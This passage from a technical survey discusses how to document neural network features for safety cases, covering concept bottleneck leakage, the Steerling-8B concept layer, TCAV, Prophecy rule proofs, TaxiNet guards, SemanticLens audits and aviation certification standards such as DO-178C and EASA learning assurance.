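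However, one x-ray model with λ lowered to 0.01 graded slightly less accurately when the researchers replaced its concept values with the correct ones. Its second part had evidently learned to use those neurons for something other than the concepts they were named after.

### Concepts as the vocabulary of a safety case

Engineers in the car industry wanted named concepts for a purpose closer to documentation. They have to support a new system with a safety case. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a defensible justification that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Even writing the requirements is hard for a network that detects pedestrians, because there are no agreed terms for what happens between the pixels and the answer. *Concept Enforcement and Modularization for the ISO 26262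 Safety Case* (Schwalbe and Schmid, 2020) proposed identifying human concepts in the network's intermediate output, or forcing them into it, so that requirements could refer to them. ISO 26262 is the industry's functional safety standard.

Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, turned this idea into a procedure. Engineers first pick the concepts and relations that matter for the task, such as those a generator of synthetic street scenes already needs. They use these to define a formal language, in which they write rules such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian". A solver then checks whether the network satisfies the rules. If the network breaks one, the engineers retrain it with counterexamples and an extra loss term. Schwalbe and Schels also suggest splitting the network at the layers where the concepts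 appear, which would give reviewers several smaller modules to assess.

This would link a requirement to a part of the network, which features found after training do not do. A reviewer could trace the rule about heads to the unit for heads, and back. But the concept here is an additional output of an intermediate layer, and everything else in that layer can still influence the decision. Koh and colleagues point out that changing the concept output by hand in this kind of network does not change the final prediction. The engineers would therefore need separate evidence that the pedestrian decision depends on heads. Schwalbe and Schels propose measuring this with attribution. Their experiment only looked for digits in a traffic-sign classifier they had already trained, so it did not test whether forcing a concept into a network during training works, or what drawbacks it has.

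### When the name is true and the record is misleading

Leakage is the main objection to fixing features in advance. A unit leaks if its value carries information beyond the concept it is named after and the rest of the network can use that information. Suppose the correct arthritis grade is the number of signs present out of two, bone spurs and bone cysts, but the concept list includes only spurs. Training the two parts together could produce this:

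| Spur | Cyst | Value of the "bone spur" unit | Correct grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.05 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.30 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0.70 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.95 | 2 |

If a reviewer counts any value above 0.5 as a spur, the unit is right every time. The second part can also get every grade right, because the unit's four values also carry information about cysts. A feature record that listed the activation condition as "bone spur" would pass an accuracy test but omit half of what the unit is used for. Corrections can also introduce errors. If a radiologist confirms a spur by setting the unit to 1, this moves it close to 0.95, and a patient with a spur and no cyst who had the correct grade now gets one that is too high.

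Evidence that this happens in real models came soon after the first bottleneck results. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) applied interpretability methods to trained bottleneck models and found that their concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), its heatmaps showed that a unit can predict its concept accurately without relying only on the relevant part of the image. Also in 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous concept values let the second part of the model pick up information about other concepts or about the final answer.

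Researchers measure leakage with mutual information, written *I*, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If *C*ᵢ is the correct value of a concept, *Ĉ*ᵢ is the unit's value and *Y* is the correct output, there is task leakage when

*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)

and leakage between concepts when *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) for some other concept *j*. In the table above, if the four cases are equally common, knowing whether there is a spur gives 0.5 bits of information about the grade. The unit's value gives all 1.5 bits, so the unit leaks 1 bit. In a real network, the values are continuous and often have many dimensions, so researchers can only estimate these quantities.

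*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs on two such measures, with one training run each. Zero means no leakage.

| Design | Task leakage | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings (a vector for each concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Concept embeddings were meant to recover some of the accuracy that a bottleneck loses. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that they tend to make leakage worse, since a vector can hold more information than a single number, and the figures are consistent with this. The energy-based design scores best on leakage because it predicts the output from the image instead of from its concepts, so nothing depends on its concept values. A reviewer who saw only the leakage score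 would therefore choose the design whose feature records explain its output least.

The most direct remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second part. In the toy example, this removes the information about cysts, and the model then gets the grade right only half the time. Training the two parts separately has a similar effect, because the second part never learns what the intermediate values mean. This may explain part of the gap between 19.9 and 24.0 per cent on the birds. Koh and colleagues attribute the better result to the jointly trained model's ability to modify the concepts.

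Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is worth keeping. A concept list is complete only if the input gives no further information about the output once the concepts are known, and real lists are rarely complete. For example, a list that leaves out scales is not enough to identify reptiles reliably. The paper calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections. It reports that models can achieve this if training also minimises the output error that remains when all the concepts are set to their correct values.

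That would fix the radiologist's problem, but only part of the reviewer's. The record could then accurately describe what happens when someone corrects the concept, but its activation condition would still be incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concept values alone cannot fully explain a prediction when the list is incomplete, and adds that this is equally true of models without leakage. But leakage matters for a bank that has to show its model ignores nationality. In a strict bottleneck with no leakage, the bank could check what each listed concept reveals about nationality. With leakage, the unit for length of employment could carry that information without any sign of it in the list.

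### Choosing the concepts, and what goes around them

Someone has to choose the concepts and label the examples. For the x-rays, radiologists had already recorded the ten concepts, which they use to grade arthritis. One bottleneck model also needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. The bird labels were noisier, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave all its photographs the same attributes. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled black-winged, even when its wings are out of sight. A unit trained on these labels may learn to detect crows instead of black wings, so its record would need to explain how the labels were made.

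Labelling by hand is no longer always necessary. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) attributes this to models trained on image-text pairs, which can score a picture against a written concept without labelled examples. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that bottleneck models built this way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests their concept lists are incomplete too. The method also needs concepts that people can put into words and a model that can recognise them, and specialised fields may have neither.

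Designers often make up for missing concepts by adding a side channel, which carries information from the input to the output without passing through the named concepts. The drawback, which Koh and colleagues discuss, is that the side channel may also carry information about a named concept, such as bone spurs. Setting the spur unit to 0 would then not fully remove the spur from the calculation, and the effect recorded for the unit would be only part of the concept's effect.

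### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

Both objections apply to the largest attempt so far, a language model with 8 billion parameters that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. The company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to concepts, input and training data. Earlier language models with concept layers were much smaller and had far fewer concepts.

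Guide Labs' technical report *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues for fixing features first more forcefully than Koh and colleagues did. It argues that methods such as SAEs explain a model whose training did nothing to encourage explainable parts. Guide Labs therefore wrote a "semantic card" for each concept before training, with a short label, a one-sentence description and a set of characteristic words. Of the eight fields in a feature record, the card covers the activation condition, and the other seven have to be measured.

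Guide Labs labelled the training text automatically. It extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into 33,732 concepts, and trained a smaller model to apply these to about 11 billion passages. To check the concepts' names, it showed people the characteristic words for a sample of concepts and asked them to rate possible names from 1 to 5. The machine-written names averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. In an earlier round, however, the annotators found a recognisable concept in the words only 55 per cent of the time. The test also measures only how well a name fits a list of words, so a concept could score well and still be active in the wrong places.

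Just before the output, the model splits its activation vector **h** into three parts:

**h** = **k** + **u** + **ε**

Here **k** is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, **u** is the corresponding sum for 101,196 concepts that the model learned without names, and **ε** is the remainder. The output step is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. Because the concept layer comes last, no later nonlinear layers can distort these attributions, as they can with an SAE. However, the 32 layers that compute **h** remain as hard to interpret as in any other model.

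The estimated loss of accuracy depends on the comparison. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size scored between 48.2 and 67.3 after training with 2 to 16 times as much compute. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 46.4 and Llama 3 8B scored 65.4. These models differ in much more than the concept layer. Guide Labs also trained small models with and without the layer on the same data, and found that those with it performed slightly worse, by a margin that did not grow with compute. This is better evidence, but the largest of those runs used less than 0.5 per cent of the compute used to train Steerling-8B.

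Guide Labs reports that 87.6 per cent of the output score, by magnitude, comes from concepts rather than the remainder **ε**. That figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, and three-quarters of the concepts have no semantic card, so it does not measure how much of a prediction the cards cover. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the company describes finding thousands of meaningful concepts that it had not trained the model to learn, such as British spelling and typing errors. Their names came after training, like the labels of SAE latents. The remainder is a side channel too. When Guide Labs removed it from a smaller test model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, dropped from about 36 to 31 per cent, so the company kept it.

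The report acknowledges that leakage can make a concept's card incomplete. If a concept named "sports" also carries information about gender, the card omits this, even though the concept's contribution to the output is still calculated correctly. To limit leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own concepts with the labelled ones during training, as Koh and colleagues did when they trained the parts separately. It then phased out the substitution because a model in use has no labels to rely on. The company also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts, and the final stage of training reduced the measured overlap by 19 per cent. But this measures only whether **k** and **u** duplicate each other, so a "sports" concept that also carried information about gender could score well if the unnamed concepts did not carry it too.

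Changing a concept by hand worked only partly at first. After the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts tested never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Guide Labs then trained the model further to respond to such changes. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score for the intended concept's presence in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. So even when engineers specify a feature in advance, they have to train and test its effect on the output separately.

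### Contracts at the boundary

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) proposes fixing the vocabulary at the boundary of the network instead of inside it. The paper considers machines such as self-driving cars, in which a neural network interprets the sensor data and a symbolic part, working with explicit objects and rules, decides what to do. Engineers would write a contract for everything that passes between the two.

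Much of the contract would cover the same things as NASA's interface documents, including units, coordinate systems and how long a value is valid. Other entries are specific to learned components. A network that reports a pedestrian should also supply its evidence, an estimate of its uncertainty and the conditions under which the detection is reliable. For example, the contract might state that in daylight with a clean camera, the reported position is within half a metre in 99 per cent of cases. When a condition fails, the network should report "unknown" or a degraded status instead of a guess. Zheng and colleagues want the contract to be versioned along with the model and its training data. They would let language models draft contracts, but not approve them.

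Such a contract records what engineers assume and expect, but Zheng and colleagues are clear that it guarantees nothing by itself. Their paper is a research agenda, so there are no results yet on how well networks satisfy contracts of this kind. The arrangement is less vulnerable than a concept bottleneck to leakage, which does harm when the component receiving a concept value has learned to use information in it beyond what the concept's name describes. A braking rule that an engineer wrote by hand uses the pedestrian value only as the contract defines it. However, everything inside the perception network stays undocumented. If the network detects pedestrians by the pavement they usually stand on, testing it against the contract will expose this only if the tests include a pedestrian in the road.

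## The view that only the features a requirement needs should be documented

If a bank's loan model must ignore nationality, a reviewer needs to know whether anything inside the model tracks nationality and affects the score. Records of the features for punctuation or street names are unlikely to help. On this third view, engineers should therefore start from a requirement, look for the internal properties that bear on it, and document only those. Each record is then linked to a requirement, unlike the entries in Neuronpedia. Engineers also don't have to explain millions of other latents or choose every concept before training. Most arguments for this view come from people who built tools for testing and auditing networks and proving properties of them, and few of them were writing about documentation.

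### Testing one chosen concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, gave the approach an early form with a method called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. The analyst brings a concept, such as stripes, and fits a concept vector from example photographs. TCAV then estimates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for a class, such as zebra. For an input *x*, the sensitivity is

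*S*(*x*) = **g**(*x*) · **v**

where **v** is the concept vector and **g**(*x*) is the gradient, which lists how fast the zebra score rises with each neuron's activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

In the earlier toy network, the output score was twice the first neuron plus the second, so the gradient is (2, 1) for every input. The citations direction, (0.6, 0.8), has a sensitivity of 2, and the dialogue direction, (0.6, −0.8), has a sensitivity of 0.4. Both sensitivities are always positive, so both concepts get the maximum TCAV score of 1, although citations affect the output five times as strongly. Kim and colleagues note that another measure could account for the size of the effect.

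Any random set of photographs also produces a direction, which may be meaningless. The researchers therefore typically fit the vector 500 times against different random photographs and reject the concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This test removed dots as an apparent influence on the zebra classification in one layer. In a controlled experiment, they trained networks on photographs with captions that were sometimes wrong, then removed the captions to see whether each network had relied on the image or the caption. TCAV's results closely matched what they found. Fifty people who used heatmaps instead correctly identified which mattered more 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

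A record about one medical sign can be enough to suggest to a reviewer where a network's error comes from. A network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 often graded mild cases as moderate. TCAV gave a high score for the mild grade to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of moderate disease, and a doctor consulted by the researchers said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight.

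### Reading a contract off the neurons

Prophecy, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center and Carnegie Mellon University, needs no concept. The engineer states a property of the output, and the tool looks for a condition on the neurons that implies it. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the method with a very small network. Its first two neurons compute

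*a*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and *a*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

and the next two compute

*b*₁ = max(0, 0.5*a*₁ − 0.2*a*₂) and *b*₂ = max(0, −0.5*a*₁ + 0.1*a*₂)

The score for class 1 is *b*₁ − *b*₂, and the score for class 2 is *b*₂ − *b*₁. A neuron is "on" if its activation is above zero. For five inputs, the first layer looks like this:

| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | First neuron | Second neuron | Does the network answer class 1? |
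|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | On | Off | Yes |
| (1, −1) | On | Off | Yes |
| (1, 0) | On | On | Yes |
| (4, 3) | On | On | No |
| (0, 1) | Off | On | No |

A decision tree sorts the inputs by checking one neuron at a time. The answer is class 1 whenever the first neuron is on and the second is off, so this becomes a candidate rule. When both are on, the answer varies and there is no rule. The candidate rule is easy to prove. If *a*₂ = 0 and *a*₁ is positive, then *b*₁ is 0.5*a*₁ and *b*₂ is zero, so class 1 has the higher score. The proof covers every possible input, including those missing from the table, and does not depend on what either neuron represents. However, the rule does not cover (1, 0), which also belongs to class 1.

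*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turned the method into a command-line tool. The user supplies a trained network, a set of inputs and the output property. Prophecy records the activations at one layer, either as on or off or as exact values, and notes which outputs have the property. It then fits a decision tree and keeps as rules only the branches whose training examples all have the property. It tests each rule on separate data. Finally, it passes the rule that covers the most training examples to Marabou, a solver that searches for an input that breaks the rule. If Marabou shows that no such input exists, the rule is proved.

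The published example is a network that reads handwritten digits. A rule's precision is the share of images satisfying it that the network correctly recognises as a given digit. Its recall is the share of correctly recognised images of that digit that satisfy the rule.

| | Rule for digit 5 | Rule for digit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Last, with 10 neurons | The one before, with 32 neurons |
| Conditions | 12 limits on activations | 15 neurons on or off |
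| Training images covered | 4,332 | 917 |
| Precision on test data | 100% | 94.66% |
| Recall on test data | 78.18% | 18.44% |
| First attempt at a proof | Succeeded against all nine other digits | Succeeded against six of the nine |
| Time | 15 seconds | 20 minutes for the whole process |

The rule for 5 looks far better, in large part because of the layer it uses. The ten neurons appear to be the network's final scores for the ten digits. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets an upper limit for each of the others. Eight of those limits are below 2,202.6, so any image that satisfies the rule must score higher for 5 than for those eight digits. Only 9, with a limit of 2,664, could still score higher than 5. The rule therefore adds little to the fact that the network answers 5 when its score for 5 is clearly the highest. Gopinath and colleagues warned in 2019 that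 rules from a layer too close to the output can be uninteresting. The rule for 2 describes an earlier stage of the computation, but it covers less than a fifth of the recognised 2s, and about one in nineteen of the test images that satisfy it is not a correctly recognised 2.

### When the proof covers less than the rule

Marabou does not check a rule for every image that satisfies it. Prophecy first finds the lowest and highest value of each pixel among the supporting training images, and does the same for each neuron in the layer. It then asks for a proof within this box:

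for every **x** with **x**min ≤ **x** ≤ **x**max and **v**min ≤ *F*(**x**) ≤ **v**max, the score for 5 is higher than the score for any other digit

where *F*(**x**) is the activation vector at the chosen layer. For the digit 2, Marabou ruled out the answers 4 to 9 within the box but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

When a proof attempt fails, Prophecy tries a smaller region. It first limits the neurons to the values they have for one supporting image, then limits the pixels to that image too. The last attempt always succeeds, because only one image is left and the network gives the right answer for it. A rule marked as proved may therefore hold for a large region of images, or only for a single image that anyone could check by running the network.

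Even a successful first attempt at a proof leaves out some images that the rule covers. If none of the 4,332 images has ink in a certain corner pixel, a new 5 with a speck there is outside the box, even if it meets all 12 conditions. The recall of 78.18 per cent is for the rule, so a feature record would need a separate figure for the share of test images inside the proved region.

Experiments in 2019 on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, show how a pattern inside a neural network can help prove that the network meets a requirement. The network receives the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and chooses among five advisories. One requirement was that it report no conflict for a certain range of these inputs, and a direct proof took about 31 minutes. The researchers found a pattern in the fifth of six hidden layers that 109,417 sample inputs satisfied. They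 then proved in 2 minutes that inputs in the required range always lead to the pattern, and in 5 minutes that the pattern always leads to "no conflict". This resembles traceability in ordinary software because a reviewer can follow the requirement through an identifiable state of the network.

However, the proof worked only when the pattern fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. A record of this strengthened pattern is almost a copy of the layer's state, so a reviewer can no longer tell from it which few neurons matter. For a broader requirement, the original pattern covered only 5,276 of the 7,618 relevant samples, so it could not support the whole proof.

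Larger networks also make it easier to find rules that hold by chance. Gopinath and colleagues used their 2025 tool to look for rules that predict when CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, would label cars and trucks correctly. They had 497 images and 263,168 activations for each image. One rule for correct answers had perfect precision on the training images but only 66.99 per cent on the test images. The published percentages imply that CLIP was right on 100 of the 149 test images, so picking test images at random would have given about the same precision.

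### Rules as guards on a taxiing aircraft

An unproven rule can still be useful if a system checks it during operation. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, tested this on TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. The requirements are that the aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the line or turned more than 35 degrees from it.

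The researchers used the method behind Prophecy to find conditions on the activations in TaxiNet's last three hidden layers that are associated with estimates wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image's activations meet one of these conditions, the system discards the estimate and takes another picture. After a set number of consecutive failures, it stops or switches to a safe mode. The check adds little computation because the network already computes these activations.

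Of 11,108 test images, 9,125 passed. To measure accuracy, the researchers divided position into five zones and heading into three.

| | All images | Images that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the correct zone | 62.39% | 65.78% |
| Heading in the correct zone | 69.99% | 76% |

The gains are modest. According to the published counts, TaxiNet put the heading in the wrong zone for 3,333 images, and the guard stopped 1,143 of these, about a third. It also discarded 840 images for which the zone was right. These counts measure the guard's performance only roughly, because the zones are coarser than the errors the rules were designed to catch.

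Păsăreanu and colleagues then put the measured error rates into a probabilistic model of the whole aircraft. The guard made the aircraft less likely to break either requirement, and the system rarely had to abort. This result assumes that the images in use resemble the test images. The model also gives each image the same 17.9 per cent chance of failing, whatever happened to the last one, so ten failures in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. Fog or a dirty lens would affect all ten images, so the real probability could be much higher.

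The guard worked although nobody had said what its neurons represent. For many requirements this is enough, just as engineers can set a temperature limit for brakes without knowing why they fail above it. Knowing what the neurons represent matters when circumstances change. If an airport repainted its centre lines, an engineer who knew that a rule depended on the brightness of the paint could predict trouble. An engineer who had only a list of numerical limits would have to test the guard again.

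### Writing requirements in concepts

A requirement for a truck detector might mention wheels, which limits on numbered neurons do not. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, designed a language called Con-spec for requirements of this kind. It has two basic statements. One is that the network assigns an image to a certain class, and the other is that one concept is more strongly present in the image than another. Engineers join them with "and", "or" and "not". For example,

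predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

requires wheels to be more strongly present than ears whenever the network answers "truck".

The language itself does not define how strongly a concept is present. Mangal and colleagues left this to CLIP. CLIP converts both images and captions into vectors, and its training makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. The researchers averaged its vectors for several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", to get a direction for "metallic". They then fitted a translation from the network under study into CLIP's space:

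**z** = *M***w** + **d**

Here **w** is the network's activation vector for an image, and *M* and **d** are fitted to bring **z** as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same image. The strength of a concept is the cosine of the angle between **z** and the concept's direction.

The network in their case study sorts images into ten classes, and people had already labelled the images with 18 attributes. The researchers counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70 per cent of its training images had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes, including wheels and text. Comparing each with the 12 others gives 72 statements, such as wheels > wings, and the ten classes together give 522. Most statements for trucks held on a large share of the test images, but those about text held on far fewer. The statements about text also did worse when the researchers applied CLIP directly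 to the images, without the network, so the fault probably lies with CLIP or the captions, although a reviewer who saw only the failed check could easily have blamed the network.

Because the last step of this network is linear, a solver can check a requirement in seconds. It searches for an activation vector that the network would label "truck" even though ears are stronger than wheels. The requirements held only in small regions. Boxes around all the images that the network labelled as trucks contained many violations, often because they also included activations unlike those of real images. Smaller boxes based on Prophecy's kind of rule contained fewer. But three of the boxes without violations contained only one valid input, so those results have the same weakness as Prophecy's last attempt.

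Mangal and colleagues state that their proofs are sound only relative to this reading of the concepts. On test images, the translation accounts for 78.6 per cent of the variance in CLIP's vectors, and the unexplained variance could matter. In one example, they use a photograph of a plane that the network misclassified as a ship. CLIP classified the photograph itself correctly, but the translated vector gave "ship". They count this as evidence that the two spaces do not match perfectly. For a reviewer it is partly reassuring, because the translation reproduced the network's mistake. It would be worse if the translation corrected such mistakes, since the check could then find wheels that the network had not detected.

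A proof in Con-spec, like a concept vector on its own, does not show whether the network uses the concept. The wheels concept could be stronger than the ears concept in every image labelled "truck" even if the network decided by the shape of the cargo box. Mangal and colleagues nevertheless describe a satisfied requirement as a sign that the network answers for the right reasons.

### Sorting every neuron by a requirement

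TCAV and Con-spec both cover only what someone asks about. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* by sorting every neuron in a layer according to the reviewer's expectations. They wanted to validate a network's parts as engineers validate an aircraft's. Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the German research institute where they developed the method, gives the example of the Airbus A340-600, for which engineers must understand and document the function of over four million parts.

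For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most strongly, about 30 in the main experiments, and crops them to the part that matters. A model such as CLIP converts these crops into vectors, and their average represents the neuron. The reviewer then lists valid and spurious concepts in words. For each list, the neuron's score is

*a* = the highest value, over the concepts *c* in the list, of *s*(*c*, neuron) − *s*(empty, neuron)

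where *s* is the cosine similarity and "empty" is a caption with no content. Suppose a neuron has a similarity of 0.31 to "curved horns", 0.22 to "palm tree" and 0.24 to the empty caption. It scores 0.07 on the valid list and −0.02 on the spurious one, so it counts as valid for recognising an ox. A neuron with no positive score on either list is unexpected, and someone should look at it. Reviewers can use attribution to begin with the neurons that matter most to the decision.

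The unexpected group proved useful in the ox example. The researchers found that some neurons matching none of their concepts responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, because many of the photographs show farmers ploughing with oxen. They could then add these concepts to the spurious list. To test whether the concepts affected the network's answer, the researchers generated images of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox. The network's top five answers included "ox" for more than half of these images. The network did not rely only on valid concepts for any of 26 other classes. For example, it used snow to recognise shovels and children to recognise screwdrivers.

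Partial documentation is less misleading when it includes a list of unexpected neurons, because reviewers can see how much the requirement's vocabulary leaves out. However, the list can be long. In VGG-16, an older network, many neurons matched neither list, partly because they responded to several unrelated things.

The sorting also depends on which model serves as interpreter. Dreyer and colleagues point out that zebra stripes and fish stripes are similar in meaning but may function quite differently in a network that has to tell the two animals apart. An interpreter that labels both "stripes" would give two different parts the same description. For medical images, the researchers used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. A reviewer in a field without such a specialised model would have a weaker interpreter.

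### The melanoma audit

The medical audit examined a VGG-16 network that distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from other skin lesions. The researchers listed valid features, which were signs dermatologists look for, such as an asymmetric lesion, a ragged border or a blue-white veil. They also listed spurious features, including hairs, plasters, rulers and red skin. SemanticLens found neurons that responded to features from both lists. Among the spurious ones, neuron 403 responded to measurement scales, neuron 508 to blue plasters and neuron 272 to red skin. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma.

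The researchers tried two repairs. In the first, they removed the 40 neurons they had labelled as spurious from the 512 in the layer before the output. In the second, they retrained the network without the affected images and pasted artefacts such as plasters onto the rest at random, so that the network would learn to ignore them. Both repairs raised accuracy on clean images, with accuracy for melanoma rising from 71.4 to 72.8 per cent.

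The researchers then added a red tint to images of other lesions. Even without the 40 neurons, the network's accuracy on these images fell by over 20 per cent, so redness must have reached the output through some of the 472 neurons they had kept. The description of neuron 272 may well be accurate, but removing the neuron did not remove the influence of red skin. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts.

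The bank would face the same problem. A record of a few neurons can support a requirement that certain conditions must lead to a certain output, as long as the record states where the rule holds. But a requirement that nationality must have no influence applies to every route through the network. To support it with feature records, the bank would need either the complete inventory that partial documentation was supposed to avoid, or a design in which nothing can bypass the listed features. The test that exposed the remaining fault in the melanoma network relied on tinted photographs and a count of the wrong answers, without using any feature records.

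## The view that documents should cover data and behaviour instead

The tinted photographs revealed the fault in the melanoma network without anyone looking inside it. Some engineers would rely entirely on this kind of evidence, documenting what data a network learned from, how they trained it and how it performed in tests. Few of them have argued against feature records themselves, so the view described here is inferred from their practice, mostly in aviation, where regulators have made the most progress in deciding what to accept instead of a description of a network's internals.

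### Why weights cannot be linked to requirements

Software on certified aircraft normally follows DO-178C, a standard with five levels of criticality, from Level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to Level E for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Developers start from high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, and refine them into low-level requirements precise enough to write code from without further information. Then they link requirements, code and tests in both directions. Zietsman (2026) notes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code with no requirement behind it is a certification finding, even if it works correctly.

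A requirement might state that the aircraft shall warn the pilot when it is below 500 feet with the landing gear up. In ordinary code, a reviewer can point to the line that compares the altitude with 500 and the line that sounds the warning. A small neural network could learn the same function from examples, but it would have no line for 500 feet, because the threshold would depend on many weights together. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, conclude that a network cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. They assume that nobody can in practice map the values of trained weights to particular functions.

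Dmitriev and colleagues also rule out the shortcut of putting a large network's weights in a separate data file, as DO-178C allows for settings such as configuration tables. Developers would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. This is practical for a short table, but they consider it impossible for a large network.

Their solution avoids the problem by treating the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, from which programmers write the code for its arithmetic. The high-level requirements are still written in words, and ordinary tests can cover them. At Level D, DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to trace or review the weights. The argument would fail at Level C, which does have such objectives.

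### Why one test can cover a whole network

For more critical software, DO-178C also requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests execute. A test of the gear warning at 3,000 feet doesn't execute the line that sounds the warning, so the developers know they need another test. A line that no test executes may also be code that nobody asked for. The strictest measure requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the gear warning, this takes three tests: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down.

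The network performs the same multiplications and additions at 3,000 feet as at 300, so a single test at either altitude executes all of them. The step that sets negative values to zero has two possible outcomes, but in a network of any size, one test will normally cover both because some neurons will be above zero and others below it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can give 100 per cent coverage. The developers could therefore reach full coverage without knowing whether the warning works at low altitude.

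### Links to data, training and tests

*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), written by engineers at the aviation company Xwing, compares radar with cameras as ways to detect other aircraft. Engineers understand radar well enough to model every step from the emitted pulse to the detection, but they have no practical model of all the ways light and weather can affect a photograph. The paper therefore proposes treating the trained network as a black box and measuring its performance statistically.

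This still takes a lot of documentation. The network's answer depends on the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the network, and the input image. Only the image changes in flight, so a developer who keeps every version of the rest can show exactly how the network was produced. The final tests use a separate certification dataset, which the developer, or ideally an independent party, collects on different flights. Requirements are written as limits on performance, such as a maximum rate of missed aircraft, with stricter limits for dangerous cases like a nearby intruder.

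These limits are meaningful only within a stated operating domain. Gariel and colleagues propose that the developer list every external condition the system may meet, such as weather, time of day and traffic, and the expected proportion of each. The certification data must then cover the whole list.

Aravantinos and Diehl had already worked out which records could replace the documents that DO-178C expects.

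| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | High-level requirements |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture and training settings |
| Source code | Hand-written code for the architecture, plus the trained weights |
| High-level tests | Test data, on which nobody expects a perfect score |
| Low-level tests | None |

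Linking a requirement to the training data is difficult. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in urban settings, every image in the dataset links to it, so the links don't justify including any particular image. Aravantinos and Diehl would first divide "urban" into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and link each image to one of them. A shortage of roundabout images would then be easy to see. An anonymous reviewer, whose comments they published with the paper, objected that this gives no confidence that the trained network will meet the requirement. The objection is fair, because the links explain why each image is in the dataset, but only tests can show what the network learned from it.

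They would also link each version of the network to the previous one, with a measurement showing the improvement. They admit that a developer could defeat this by submitting only the last version and claiming it was a lucky first attempt.

### What European and American regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. They must also show that the network performs as required and handles new inputs and small disturbances well enough. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the objectives require developers to check that the data are complete and correctly labelled, and to record every step from raw data to the final model. Developers must also test the model on independent data and put a numerical bound on how well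 its performance carries over to new inputs. An EASA research project has been studying practical ways to establish such bounds.

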